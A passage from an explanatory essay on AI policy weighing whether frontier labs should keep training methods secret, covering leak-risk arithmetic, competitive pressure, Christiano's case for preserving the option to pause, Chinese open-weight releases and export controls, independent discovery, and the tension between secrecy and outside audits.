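If one laboratory made its own methods perfectly secure, the chance of a leak would fall only to 49%. If all four cut their individual risk to 5%, it would fall to 19%. A laboratory deciding alone would conclude that secrecy was hardly worth the effort, even though all four acting together could greatly reduce the risk.

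Aschenbrenner described the same problem with security. A laboratory whose security measures slowed its research by 10% might lose its place among American competitors, but he thought the country would be much better off with 90% of its progress protected than with all of it stolen. On his terms, the measures are worthwhile whenever leaks would otherwise give away more than a tenth of the lead. He assumed, though, that the measures would work. If they slowed research by 10% and stopped only some of the leaks, the gains and losses would be much closer.

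Competition makes an agreement hard to keep. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to Lebanon24, David Robinson, who worked on transparency in OpenAI's safety team until September, told Vox that time pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough, though its security had improved.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason for laboratories to try to withhold methods anyway. He warns that continuing AI development may become too dangerous after models and algorithms have already leaked to competitors with the same resources and a greater appetite for risk. Careful developers could then pause only by letting those competitors overtake them. They would lose less ground by pausing if the methods hadn't leaked. This argument for withholding is about preserving the option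 to pause, and it doesn't depend on any particular method being worth ten or a hundred times the compute.

### Others publish, and others discover

An agreement among American laboratories would not bind Chinese ones, and most Chinese AI companies release their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours notes that this makes it hard to earn money from the models, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But it has also made the models popular everywhere, including in the United States, so a company with little chance of selling a closed model has a good reason to keep releasing open ones.

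The Chinese government may prevent some of this spread. It has banned the export of AI technologies, including frontier models and source code, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, and has told AI companies to seek permission before raising Western money. Some companies get around the controls, mostly through Singapore, where Chinese founders have been moving their businesses. If China applied the ban strictly to open-weight releases, small groups around the world would lose their best source of capable models, and American laboratories' secrecy would matter much more to them. Both countries would then be withholding AI technology without having agreed to do so.

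Independent discovery is harder to stop than publication or theft. OpenAI probably found the Chinchilla rule first, and DeepMind then found it without a paper to work from. Many published innovations took so little compute to develop that export controls could hardly stop rivals from making similar ones. Discovery might be slower for methods that show their value only in very large training runs. For those methods, a chip shortage delays rivals even if the idea is public.

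Secrecy also makes outside supervision harder. Clark's list includes inspecting laboratories, placing auditors in them and protecting whistleblowers, as well as guarding algorithmic secrets. Each auditor who sees how a model is trained could reveal the method, and a rule limiting the details to a few dozen people would keep most inspectors out. A government that wanted both secrecy and supervision would have to vet inspectors as carefully as researchers and decide which goal to give up when the two conflicted.
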